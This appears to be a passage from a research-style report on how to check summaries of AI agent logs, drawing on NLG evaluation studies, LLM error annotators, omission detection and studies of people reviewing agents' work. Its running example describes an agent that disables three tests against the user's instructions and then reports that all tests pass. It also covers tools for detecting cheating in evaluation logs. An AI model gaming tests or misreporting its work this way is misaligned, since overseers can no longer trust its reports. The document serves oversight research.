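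Comparisons between systems also changed from run to run. The planning system by Puduppully and colleagues made slightly more errors per text than the oldest system in the first run, but nearly eight fewer in the other two. Each run had only 7 to 13 texts per system, and no two systems wrote about the same game. A company choosing between two summarizers should therefore test both on the same logs, and use many more than ten. The same annotators worked on all three runs, so the runs don't show whether a different team would find the same errors.

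Many other human evaluations are worse. When Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for language processing experiments to repeat, only 13% of papers provided enough information and were practical to reproduce. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating. They concluded that most human evaluations in the field were not repeatable, not reproducible or too flawed to be worth reproducing.

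Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report flaws that include published numbers that do not match the data. They recommend registering plans in advance, testing code, running pilot studies and correcting errors after publication. Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments, and suspects that automatic evaluations may be just as bad. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, trace many mistakes to manual steps and propose automating as many of them as is practical. People would still make the judgements, but a program could assign the texts and add up the results.

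Reporting has not improved much since then. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. They looked for 20 details that other researchers would need, such as the number of annotators and the instructions they received. The median paper reported seven. About half of the papers included the instructions. Of the papers with several annotators, about half reported how well the annotators agreed. No study calculated in advance how many texts it needed to detect a difference. Mei and colleagues also report their own annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions inconsistently, as 81% in one place and 73% in another.

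These gaps matter more when researchers use human judgements to test automatic judges. At one large conference, the share of papers in which people and language models judged the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used people to check automatic judges. If the annotators missed an error, an automatic judge that found it would appear to have raised a false alarm. Thomson and Reiter published their marked-up stories, so other researchers can check disputed cases. A company could rarely publish its agents' logs, but it could keep the marked summaries and let a second team check a sample.

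## Checking summaries automatically

Careful human marking costs about $30 for a 300-word text, so a team with thousands of log summaries can afford it only for a sample. Software can check the rest, but first somebody has to find out which errors it misses, usually by running it on texts that people have already marked and comparing the results.

### Precision and recall

Two figures describe the comparison:

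precision = real errors flagged ÷ everything flagged

recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

Thomson and Reiter give a sample text about a basketball game that contains ten errors: three wrong numbers, two wrong names, three wrong words, one misleading context and one statement that is hard to check. Suppose a checker flags the winning team's record, the day, the arena and a player's 18 points. The first three are errors but the 18 points are right, so precision is three out of four, or 0.75. The checker found three of the ten errors, so recall is 0.30.

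The F-score, which combines the two figures, is 0.43. A checker with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.75 would have the same F-score but would be more useful for screening summaries before a person reads them. The person can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to look for an error that the checker did not flag.

### The Relation Generation metric

Many researchers measured the accuracy of basketball texts with a metric called Relation Generation. A trained model extracts facts from a text, such as how many points a player scored, and the metric compares these facts with the game's statistics. Some text generators scored over 90% on it.

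Thomson and Reiter ran the metric on the 21 stories their annotators had marked. They used an extended version that also recognized days of the week and future opponents, and they combined six extraction models.

| Type of error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Name | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Word, context, not checkable, other | None found | |

The metric therefore found roughly 63 of the 184 number errors and 41 of the 105 name errors, which together make up about a quarter of all 418 errors.

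The metric missed so many errors because it can check a fact only if the text states it in the same form as the data. It can check "Solomon Hill scored 30 points" against one entry in the table, but to check "Solomon Hill posted a double-double", a program would have to count how many of Hill's statistics reached ten. The metric also missed a wrong half-time score of 64–52 because the data gave scores by quarter. It had no data on earlier games, so it could not detect that a player credited with 37 points over two games had scored 33.

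A similar checker for agent logs could compare the numbers in a summary with those in the test report. It could confirm "215 tests passed" but not "the agent fixed the failing tests", because that claim depends on two test runs and the edits between them.

### The 2021 shared task

Thomson and Reiter then invited other researchers to build better checkers. Teams could develop them on 60 marked stories, and the organisers tested them on 30 new ones containing 622 errors. Four teams took part:

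- Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF) used a rule-based program to write simple, true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in a story, their system picked the most similar true sentences, and a trained language model used them to mark errors.
- Eurecom extracted each claim, such as "18 points", worked out whose points they were, and looked them up in the data. Its system concentrated on numbers and on simple words such as "defeated".
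- The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) used rules for names and words, and a classifier to work out what each number referred to. Its rules also consulted a human-written report of the same game, which agent logs don't have.
- Laval University used table lookups and classifiers to highlight possible errors, and one person then did the final marking. The organisers scored the highlights separately as an automatic method.

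Each cell below gives recall, then precision.

| Type of error | Laval, with a person | Charles-UPF | NIJL | Laval, automatic | Eurecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.97 | 0.59, 0.79 | None found |
| Number | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.33 |
| Word | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.10 |
| Context | 0.75, 0.40 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
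| Not checkable | 0.24, 0.39 | None found | None found | 0.50, 0.19 | None found |
| All errors | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.31 |

Laval's highlights mainly saved time. The person who worked from them found 84% of the errors, about the same share as one annotator working alone under the original human protocol.

No automatic method found any context errors. Charles-UPF's system processed one sentence at a time, so it could not detect that a player who "added 15 points" was on the opposing team.

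Together, the automatic methods found 538 of the 622 errors (86%), far more than the best one alone, but combining them would also produce all their false alarms. Thomson and Reiter categorized the 84 errors that every method missed. Only 27 were simple, such as a player's statistics appearing under another player's name. Another 26 involved comparisons between the teams, such as one team "out-scoring" the other 28–28. Detecting eleven others required data from outside the game, and six errors described a group of players wrongly.

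The remaining 14 were in claims like "the only other Net to reach double figures". To check such a claim, a program has to look up the points of every player on the team and confirm that the story has already mentioned the others who reached ten. Summaries of agent logs contain similar claims. For example, "The agent changed no other test files" is true only if nothing in the whole log contradicts it.

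Thomson and Reiter warned that such errors could become a larger share of the total as text generators stopped making simple ones. This has probably happened, since current language models rarely miscopy a number from a short input.

### Language models as error annotators

A language model can mark errors from written instructions, without training on marked texts. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. The texts included 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports.

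The models and the people often marked different words. The open model DeepSeek-R1 had an F-score of only 0.23 against the crowdworkers' marks, counting only matches in the same category and giving partial credit for partial overlap. But people also disagreed with each other, and the strongest models' agreement with the crowdworkers was mostly at least as high as the agreement between two human annotators.

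Kasner and colleagues then checked samples of both the models' and the crowdworkers' marks. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct (56.4% for models that reason before answering), compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks. The comparison is rough because half of the models' sample came from a separate task on propaganda, and that sample contained equal numbers from each category, which gave rare types of error extra weight. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the reference data, since the models' correct marks had only 24% overlap with the human marks in the same category.

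The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category. They also flagged harmless rounding and sometimes misread the data, for instance by reporting that it contained no wind speeds when it did. Detailed guidelines helped; without them, Llama 3.3's F-score fell from 0.20 to 0.11. The researchers also tried adding examples for two models, which helped one and hurt the other.

The models' main advantage was cost. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds. At that price, a team can have a model check every summary and have people review the ones it flags.

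Results from 2026 are better in some respects, but marking errors is still difficult. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marking agreed on the location of translation errors with an F-score of at most 0.51. Models matched this human agreement for a few categories, including mistranslation, but had particular trouble with rare ones. Qwen3.5-397B was better than a second human round at recognizing passages that the first round had found free of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studied the mistakes that newspapers correct, such as wrong units. GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F-score of 0.52 on artificial test data.

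The output format also affects the results. A model can copy out the whole text with tags around the errors, give the position of each error as a number, or quote only the words that are wrong. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, found tagging the most robust, though quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens. Log summaries are short, so tagging them adds few extra tokens.

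### How developers validate tools for agent logs

Developers of tools for reading agent logs face the same validation problem, although most of these tools look for behaviour in logs rather than errors in summaries. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the institute built with Meridian Labs. The tool runs "scanners" over thousands of logs, each of which is a function that looks for one thing, such as a refusal, using either fixed rules or a language model.

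*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to validate a scanner. The developer runs it, samples results from every category, has people label the sample before they see the scanner's answers, and compares their labels with those answers. One careful labeller is enough for objective facts, but matters of judgement need several.

The sample should include logs that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 logs and people confirm 40. Precision is 0.80, but recall is unknown. If they also read 95 of the other 950 logs and find two problems, they can estimate that the scanner missed about 20, for a recall of 0.67. With only two problems found, the true recall could be from about 0.36 to 0.94, so estimating recall for rare problems requires much larger samples.

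Dubois and colleagues illustrate the process with a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests. A keyword search for words like "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used a language model with four defined categories. On 400 labelled samples, the scanner's F-score for telling refusals from non-refusals was 0.998. Their guide names GPT-5 as the scanning model but attributes this score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. Refusals are also among the easier things to detect, since an agent usually writes that it is refusing. After reviewing the results, they broadened one category and checked the new version against the same validation set, though a fresh sample would have been a fairer test. They list the right sample size, the effect of log length and the variation between repeated runs as open questions.

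In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes a tool it built to search test logs for cheating. Three models read each log along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The published results count cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

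CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which trade precision for recall, and then removing false alarms by hand. CAISI stored the human labels for later tests and used disagreements between the models to find unclear rules. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, though CAISI gives no figures. Ordinary work has no intended solution to supply, so a summary checker would need the user's instructions instead. CAISI later contributed its experience to the joint guide by Dubois and colleagues, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

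The research organization Transluce makes Docent, a tool for investigating large collections of logs. In an early demonstration, Docent showed that a cybersecurity test lacked software packages that the agent tried to use. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is good evidence that the finding was right, because the developers changed the supposed cause and the result changed, but they can't use it to find out what Docent missed.

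Docent can attach citations to a model's statements. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that the user turns citations on for a particular output field, and that they point to positions in the original log even if the model received only part of it. But Transluce says each step of an analysis can cite only what it received directly. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one step writes a short summary of the mistakes in each of 100 logs, and a later step sorts the summaries into categories. The later step never receives the logs, so it can cite only the summaries and, like Anthropic's second-level model, can't recover what they left out.

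Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two logs is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one. It recommends having the model measure each log separately and then comparing the measurements. For the same reason, it makes sense to ask a summary checker yes-or-no questions such as "Does the step at 10:55 support this sentence?" If asked "What is wrong with this summary?", the checker may report a problem even when the summary is fine.

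### What evidence links can establish

Suppose a summary of the invented library upgrade comes with a link for every statement:

> The agent installed the new library (step at 10:19). It edited the code (10:31 and 10:48). In the last run, 215 tests passed and none failed (10:55). The agent reported that all tests pass (11:10).

Ordinary code can confirm that each cited step exists and that figures such as 215 appear in it. A person or a language model can then judge whether the step supports the sentence. This judgment can be wrong, since the monitors in AgentMonBench often misjudged steps they were given, but it takes much less work than reading the log. Dubois and colleagues also note that scanners sometimes report things that are plainly not in the log, and that requiring them to cite a passage reduces such claims.

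Every sentence in the example passes these checks, but the summary omits the edit at 10:52, when the agent disabled three tests against the user's instructions. No sentence mentions that edit, so there is no link to check.

Links have two smaller weaknesses. First, a later step may overturn the cited one. The test run at 10:40 fully supports "Four tests fail", but that statement was out of date by 10:55. Second, a cited step may prove less than it seems to, as with the link to 11:10, which proves only that the agent made its claim.

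### Why models overlook omissions

Asking a language model whether a summary leaves anything out works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that summarize medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They tried eight versions of a judge, a language model that read the consultation and scored the note.

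The researchers measured how often a judge scored the faulty note lower than the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The eight judge versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When judging a single note, as in real use, none of the eight could usefully separate notes with omissions from clean ones. Telling the yes-or-no judges to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised detection from about 10% to just over 40%, but also raised false alarms from under 10% to 32%.

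Fox and colleagues explain that a model can compare the words of a false statement with the source, but an omission leaves no words to compare. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were poor at naming deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. A staged program, which extracted the facts without seeing the note, detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but only when the model was allowed to reason. The eight simpler judges had run without reasoning, and judges from a second model family did somewhat better, so newer models may narrow the gap.

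These methods still miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 summaries had a serious omission and the rates stayed the same, the staged program would flag about 25 of those 100, along with 24 good summaries. The single prompt would flag 37 of the 100, along with 56 good summaries. People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

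### Checks for omissions in log summaries

Agent logs have an advantage over recorded consultations because a program can extract many of the important facts without a language model. The procedure proposed below adapts the method of Fox and colleagues to the events and importance scores described earlier. Its detection rate is unknown.

1. Build the list of events from the log and the user's instructions, before anyone writes the summary.
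2. Keep only the events above a high importance threshold.
3. For each one, ask whether the summary reports it fully, partly or not at all.
4. Show the reviewer every event that is missing or incomplete, with a link to its steps.

With a threshold of 80, and with the outcome of the requested task always included, the list for the library upgrade has four events. The linked summary above would get these results:

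| Required event | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The agent installed the new library. | Fully |
| It disabled three tests, against the user's instructions. | Not at all |
| In the last run, 215 tests passed and three did not run. | Partly: the three tests are missing |
| It reported that all tests pass, which conflicts with the test report. | Partly: the conflict is missing |

The list has to be short. Fox and colleagues tried a simple version that checked each note for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged the note if any was missing. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because no real note contains that much detail. The importance scores also need written rules. Two models that graded the importance of medical facts without such rules agreed hardly more than by chance (kappa 0.18), while two that followed a written scale reached 0.66.

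Ordinary code can also check that the numbers of tests that passed, failed and did not run add up to the total. In the example, 215 and 0 do not add up to 218. If the user put certain files off limits, code can compare them with the files the agent changed and require the summary to mention any match.

A team can measure the recall of such a checker by removing facts from good summaries and counting how many removals it detects. Removing a fact completely is difficult. The careful account of the library upgrade refers to the disabled tests in four places, so deleting one sentence leaves three other references. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. They also found the flagging thresholds set on their test notes did not suit notes from commercial products, so a team should set its thresholds on its own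 logs.

The checker can't report an event that is missing from its list, and a list of known event types would not have included the hidden messages in the Hugging Face case. A person should therefore also read a random sample of the steps that no summary sentence links to. If a sample of 300 contains nothing important, up to 1% of the rest could still be important, at 95% confidence. In a collection with 50,000 unlinked steps, that is up to 500 important steps.

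## Testing whether summaries help people decide

A summary can be accurate, leave out nothing important and please its readers without changing any of their decisions. Readers may already know the facts, or trust the agent so much that they skim past a warning. A clear summary can do harm if it makes readers less inclined to check the agent's work. Evaluators who only mark errors and omissions in the text will miss these problems because they don't observe what people do after reading it.

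Asking readers to rate a text for clarity, accuracy or helpfulness is quick and cheap, but it records only their opinions. Task-based evaluation measures how well people perform a real or realistic task after reading the text. It costs more because researchers need qualified readers, tasks with known answers and a fair comparison, usually with whatever those readers use now. When Reiter and colleagues analysed BT-45's texts in 2008, they knew of no earlier data-to-text system that anyone had tested by scoring readers' decisions.

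### Expert text against graphs

Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, found that people can prefer one presentation but perform better with another. They recruited 40 neonatal intensive care staff, eight from each of five groups of doctors and nurses with different levels of experience. Each person worked through a series of cases on a screen, half presented as trend graphs and half as text, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. Two human experts wrote the texts, each of which described about 40 minutes of a baby's data without interpreting it. Some took several hours to write, according to Reiter and colleagues.

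Hospital staff tended to choose more of the appropriate actions with the text than with the graphs, and they were no slower. But most said they preferred the graphs, so a hospital that relied on their ratings would have kept the less effective display.

### The BT-45 trial

About three years later, *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with BT-45's texts as a third format. The participants were 18 doctors and 17 nurses at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, including every junior and senior doctor on the unit. The 24 scenarios came from the records of real babies and covered about 45 minutes each. Of these, 21 led up to one of seven "target" actions, such as adjusting the ventilation, with three scenarios for each action. In the other three, the right choice was to do nothing.

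A consultant and two experienced nurses each described every scenario, and then they agreed on one text per scenario. A computer scientist pointed out passages that seemed to contain medical interpretation, and the clinicians changed them. Participants also received the same background notes on the baby, whatever the format. They had three minutes to tick any number of 18 possible actions, including "no action". The researchers did not tell them that a computer had written some of the texts.

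The trial used a Latin square, a design that rotates the formats so that each person sees every format but never the same scenario twice. In simplified form:

| | Scenario set 1 | Scenario set 2 | Scenario set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of staff | Graphs | Human text | BT-45 text |
| Second group of staff | BT-45 text | Graphs | Human text |
| Third group of staff | Human text | BT-45 text | Graphs |

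Each set had eight scenarios. An easy set or an unusually able group of staff would help all three formats equally. The researchers also varied the order in which people saw the formats.

The clinicians had decided in advance which actions were appropriate, inappropriate (possibly harmful) or neutral (unnecessary but harmless). The score for a scenario was:

score = (appropriate actions chosen ÷ all appropriate actions) − (inappropriate actions chosen ÷ all inappropriate actions)

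In the 13:30 case, with its three failed attempts to insert a line, four actions were appropriate: adjusting the monitoring equipment, comforting the baby, managing its temperature and analysing a blood sample. Two were neutral and twelve were inappropriate. Someone who chose to adjust the equipment and manage the temperature, but also ordered an X-ray, would score 2/4 − 1/12 = 0.42. Selecting every action would score 0. The formula is lenient about harm, though, since choosing one harmful action in this case lowers the score by a third as much as missing one good one.

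| Format | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean time to first action, if appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 | 0.14 | 73 seconds |
| Human text | 0.39 | 0.11 | 77 seconds |
| BT-45 text | 0.34 | 0.14 | 79 seconds |

Staff scored significantly higher with the human texts than with the graphs or BT-45's texts (p < 0.05 for each comparison). Scores for the graphs and BT-45's texts did not differ significantly, and times did not differ significantly between any of the formats. A test of all three formats together narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060). But when the researchers analysed the results by scenario instead of by person, the human texts scored significantly higher than both alternatives (p < 0.005).

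Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that BT-45's texts supported decisions at least as well as the graphs. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because a trial with 35 people can miss a real difference. BT-45 was at a disadvantage in that staff used similar graphs every day but had no experience with its texts. The graphs also reflected some expert content selection, because they marked only the ward events that the human texts mentioned.

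The human texts had their own advantage because the clinicians who wrote them also decided which actions were right, and could have unintentionally given more space to facts that supported their answers. In a new trial, different people should write the texts and decide which actions are right.

The averages also hide a split between kinds of scenario, which Reiter and colleagues found by grouping the scores by target action:

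| Target action | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust breathing support (air pressure) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |

For the first five actions, staff did slightly better with BT-45's texts, averaging 0.34, than with the human texts, averaging 0.30. For the last three, they averaged 0.33 with BT-45's texts and 0.58 with the human texts. BT-45 had filtered out faulty readings, split up related temperatures and given no overview of calm periods. With only three scenarios per action, the result for each action is uncertain, but the pattern gave the developers specific faults to repair.

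### Two months on a ward

The BT-45 trial took place in a quiet room, using old records. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe how the BabyTalk system for nurses was tested for two months on the Edinburgh ward itself. Towards the end of a shift, the program wrote a summary from the live patient record in less than a minute. The outgoing or incoming nurse read it beside the baby's cot and said whether it was understandable, accurate and helpful. Fifty-four nurses made 165 assessments of 148 summaries.

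| The summary was | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Accurate | 70% | 24% | 5% |
| Helpful | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Outgoing nurses disputed a summary's accuracy in 9.6% of their assessments, and incoming nurses in 2.2%. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly overall, but outgoing nurses had just spent the shift with the baby and were better able to notice a mistake. A person reviewing an agent's run is more like an incoming nurse, so a high accuracy rating from reviewers may mean only that they found nothing suspicious.

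A live trial exposes problems that researchers did not think to include in a laboratory trial. The nurses' comments included 109 points about missing content and 46 about incorrect content. Most of the incorrect content came from bugs, and some came from mistakes in the patient records. One bug in reading a database table made the program list old problems as current ones. One nurse wrote that a very small baby's breathing tube was size 2.0 and that the summary should have mentioned it. BT-Nurse never reported tube sizes, because they are usually unimportant. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012), a later paper, adds that the electronic records were hard to process because they were meant mainly for display to staff. Developers of log summarizers can expect similar trouble with logs designed for debugging.

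But the ward trial measured nurses' opinions rather than their decisions. It had no comparison group without summaries, and nurses also had the charts and, if they were coming on shift, a spoken handover. One nurse commented that BT-Nurse had picked up a change in heart-rate trend that the nurse had missed, but nobody measured how often this happened or whether it affected a baby's care. The laboratory trial could score decisions because the researchers knew which actions were appropriate and could present the same 45 minutes of data in three ways.

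### How people review agents' work

Studies of people who oversee AI agents have begun to measure decisions too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative. It reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its standard display lists the plan and every action, with short summaries and screenshots.

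The first study showed how easily people miss errors in this display. Participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

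- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with links from phrases to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants then judged whether answers from finished runs were correct.

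| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the result. People also spent longest on the specification. Still, those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A written summary that recounts sensible steps could easily lead readers to accept wrong answers too.

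In the third study, the researchers compared the standard interface with a new one that linked the specification to the full list of actions. Twelve new participants each judged eight runs, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds, percentages and ratings:

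g = J × (average with new interface − average with standard interface) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the raw effect is −41/62, or about −0.67, and multiplying by J gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

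| Measure | Standard | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all runs | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when participants missed a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who missed an error felt more confident with the new interface. This harmful effect is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

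The change in accuracy is even less impressive in absolute numbers. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, and got 35 right with the standard one and 37 right with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they might otherwise have rejected.

One likely reason is that the specification relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green tick beside it, as though the result had been observed. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. A hurried reviewer would have less time to redo the task.

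A graph-like display did better in another experiment. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors, some in the user's prompt and some in the agent's work. Participants understood the run better and detected more errors with an interactive diagram of it than in a prompt-only condition, but they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. The flowchart's poor result does not contradict this, because the flowchart study compared it with other summaries of the run.

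*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) follows 71 cases in which participants worked with an agent on a task containing a hidden defect, such as faulty handling of refunds in a billing calculation. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, recognized the defect in 30, and also resolved it in 26. In 36 of the 45 failures, therefore, the participant never produced that evidence. A summary could help most at this stage, by directing the reviewer to the right step.

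In the trial of *AgentGUI*, participants answered 93% of questions correctly with the new interface and 80% with an existing one, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. The questions tested whether people could find facts about a run, and came with guidance on where to look. Someone could answer them all correctly and still accept bad work, because finding facts quickly is a different skill from judging the work.

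### Atlas and self-reported gains

Suh and colleagues report large gains for Atlas, the display for scientists whose agents carry out long investigations, but nearly all of these gains are based on participants' own assessments. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics they had chosen, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Both interfaces gave access to the complete log.

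| Self-reported measure | Chat and file viewer | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the agent's decisions (median) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what the run produced (median) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (median, 0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

Every participant also felt more confident about identifying the next steps in their research, but after the experience with Magentic-UI, that extra confidence is not evidence of better judgement. Suh and colleagues state that their measures do not establish whether Atlas improves the accuracy of people's checks or the quality of their research. The study had no answer key, because participants were exploring open questions of their own. Two participants who preferred Atlas did not say it had changed what they would do next.

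A lower workload is valuable in itself, and less tired reviewers may check more. The best evidence that Atlas can correct a mistaken belief comes from a follow-up in which six participants used it for about a week. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but Atlas's diagram showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. With only one case, we can't tell how often Atlas would prevent such mistakes or how often its own diagrams would cause them.

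### A proposed trial for log summaries

The BT-45 trial can serve as a model for testing summaries of agent logs. The details of the design proposed below would need a pilot study.

The test would use 24 logs of real agent runs, 12 with a known problem and 12 without. The problems should vary, and could include disabled tests, an incomplete review reported as complete, a choice the agent made that the user should have made, and a deleted file. BT-45's weak results suggest also including some runs where the right response is to repair a faulty tool or environment, and some good runs with odd but harmless events, so that reviewers can't succeed by rejecting everything unusual. Some of the bad runs should have a clean test report, because *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports interviews in which some developers treated test results as a guarantee that code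 was correct.

Each reviewer sees runs in three formats: eight as raw logs, eight with a human summary and eight with a machine summary, rotated as in the Latin square above. Every format includes the user's instructions and the finished work. Reviewers with a summary can still open the log, as they could in practice, and the software records which steps they open. If users normally read only the agent's final message, that message should be a fourth format.

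Three people who did not write any of the summaries prepare an answer key by deciding in advance which actions are appropriate for each run. They need written criteria because people's standards vary. For example, one Magentic-UI user asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and considered that probably good enough.

Reviewers have ten minutes to accept or reject the work, choose follow-up actions from a list, give a reason and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. For the library upgrade, the right decision is to reject the work, re-enable the three tests and run all 218. A reviewer who rejects the work because installation took four attempts has made the right decision but should not get credit for finding the problem.

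BT-45's formula can score the follow-up actions, but it should not score acceptance. If a list had ten inappropriate actions, accepting dangerous work would lower the score by only a tenth of a point. The researchers should instead report the share of bad runs that reviewers accepted and the share of good runs they rejected.

### How many reviewers it would take

The sample size depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Participants in the Magentic-UI study missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, or about 45%. If a good summary would reduce this to 25%, a trial would need about 86 judgements of bad runs in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Each reviewer judges four bad runs per format, so the trial would need 22 reviewers. This calculation treats judgements as independent, which they aren't, because some reviewers are better than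 others and some problems are easier to find. Thirty-six reviewers would provide a reasonable margin and divide evenly into three groups.

Researchers would need about 370 judgements per format, or more than 90 reviewers, to detect a drop from 45% to 35%. They would need roughly 1,700 judgements per interface to detect a rise from 73% to 77% correct. The Magentic-UI study had 48, so it can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

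Reviewing 24 runs at up to ten minutes each takes a reviewer as much as four hours, spread over several sessions, so 36 reviewers need up to 144 hours in total. Experts also have to write 24 summaries of long logs. A team that can't find more reviewers can still use more runs and give each reviewer a different selection. The results then depend less on a few particular problems. The BT-45 trial had this weakness because it used only three scenarios per action.

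### What would count as success

In the simplest case, the summarizer succeeds if reviewers with its summary accept fewer bad runs than reviewers with the raw log, without taking longer or rejecting more good ones. The team should set this standard before the trial and check each kind of problem separately, since a good average could hide a failure like BT-45's with monitoring equipment. The human summaries show how much room there is for improvement. If even those don't help, the problem may be the reviewers' task or the time limit rather than the summarizer.

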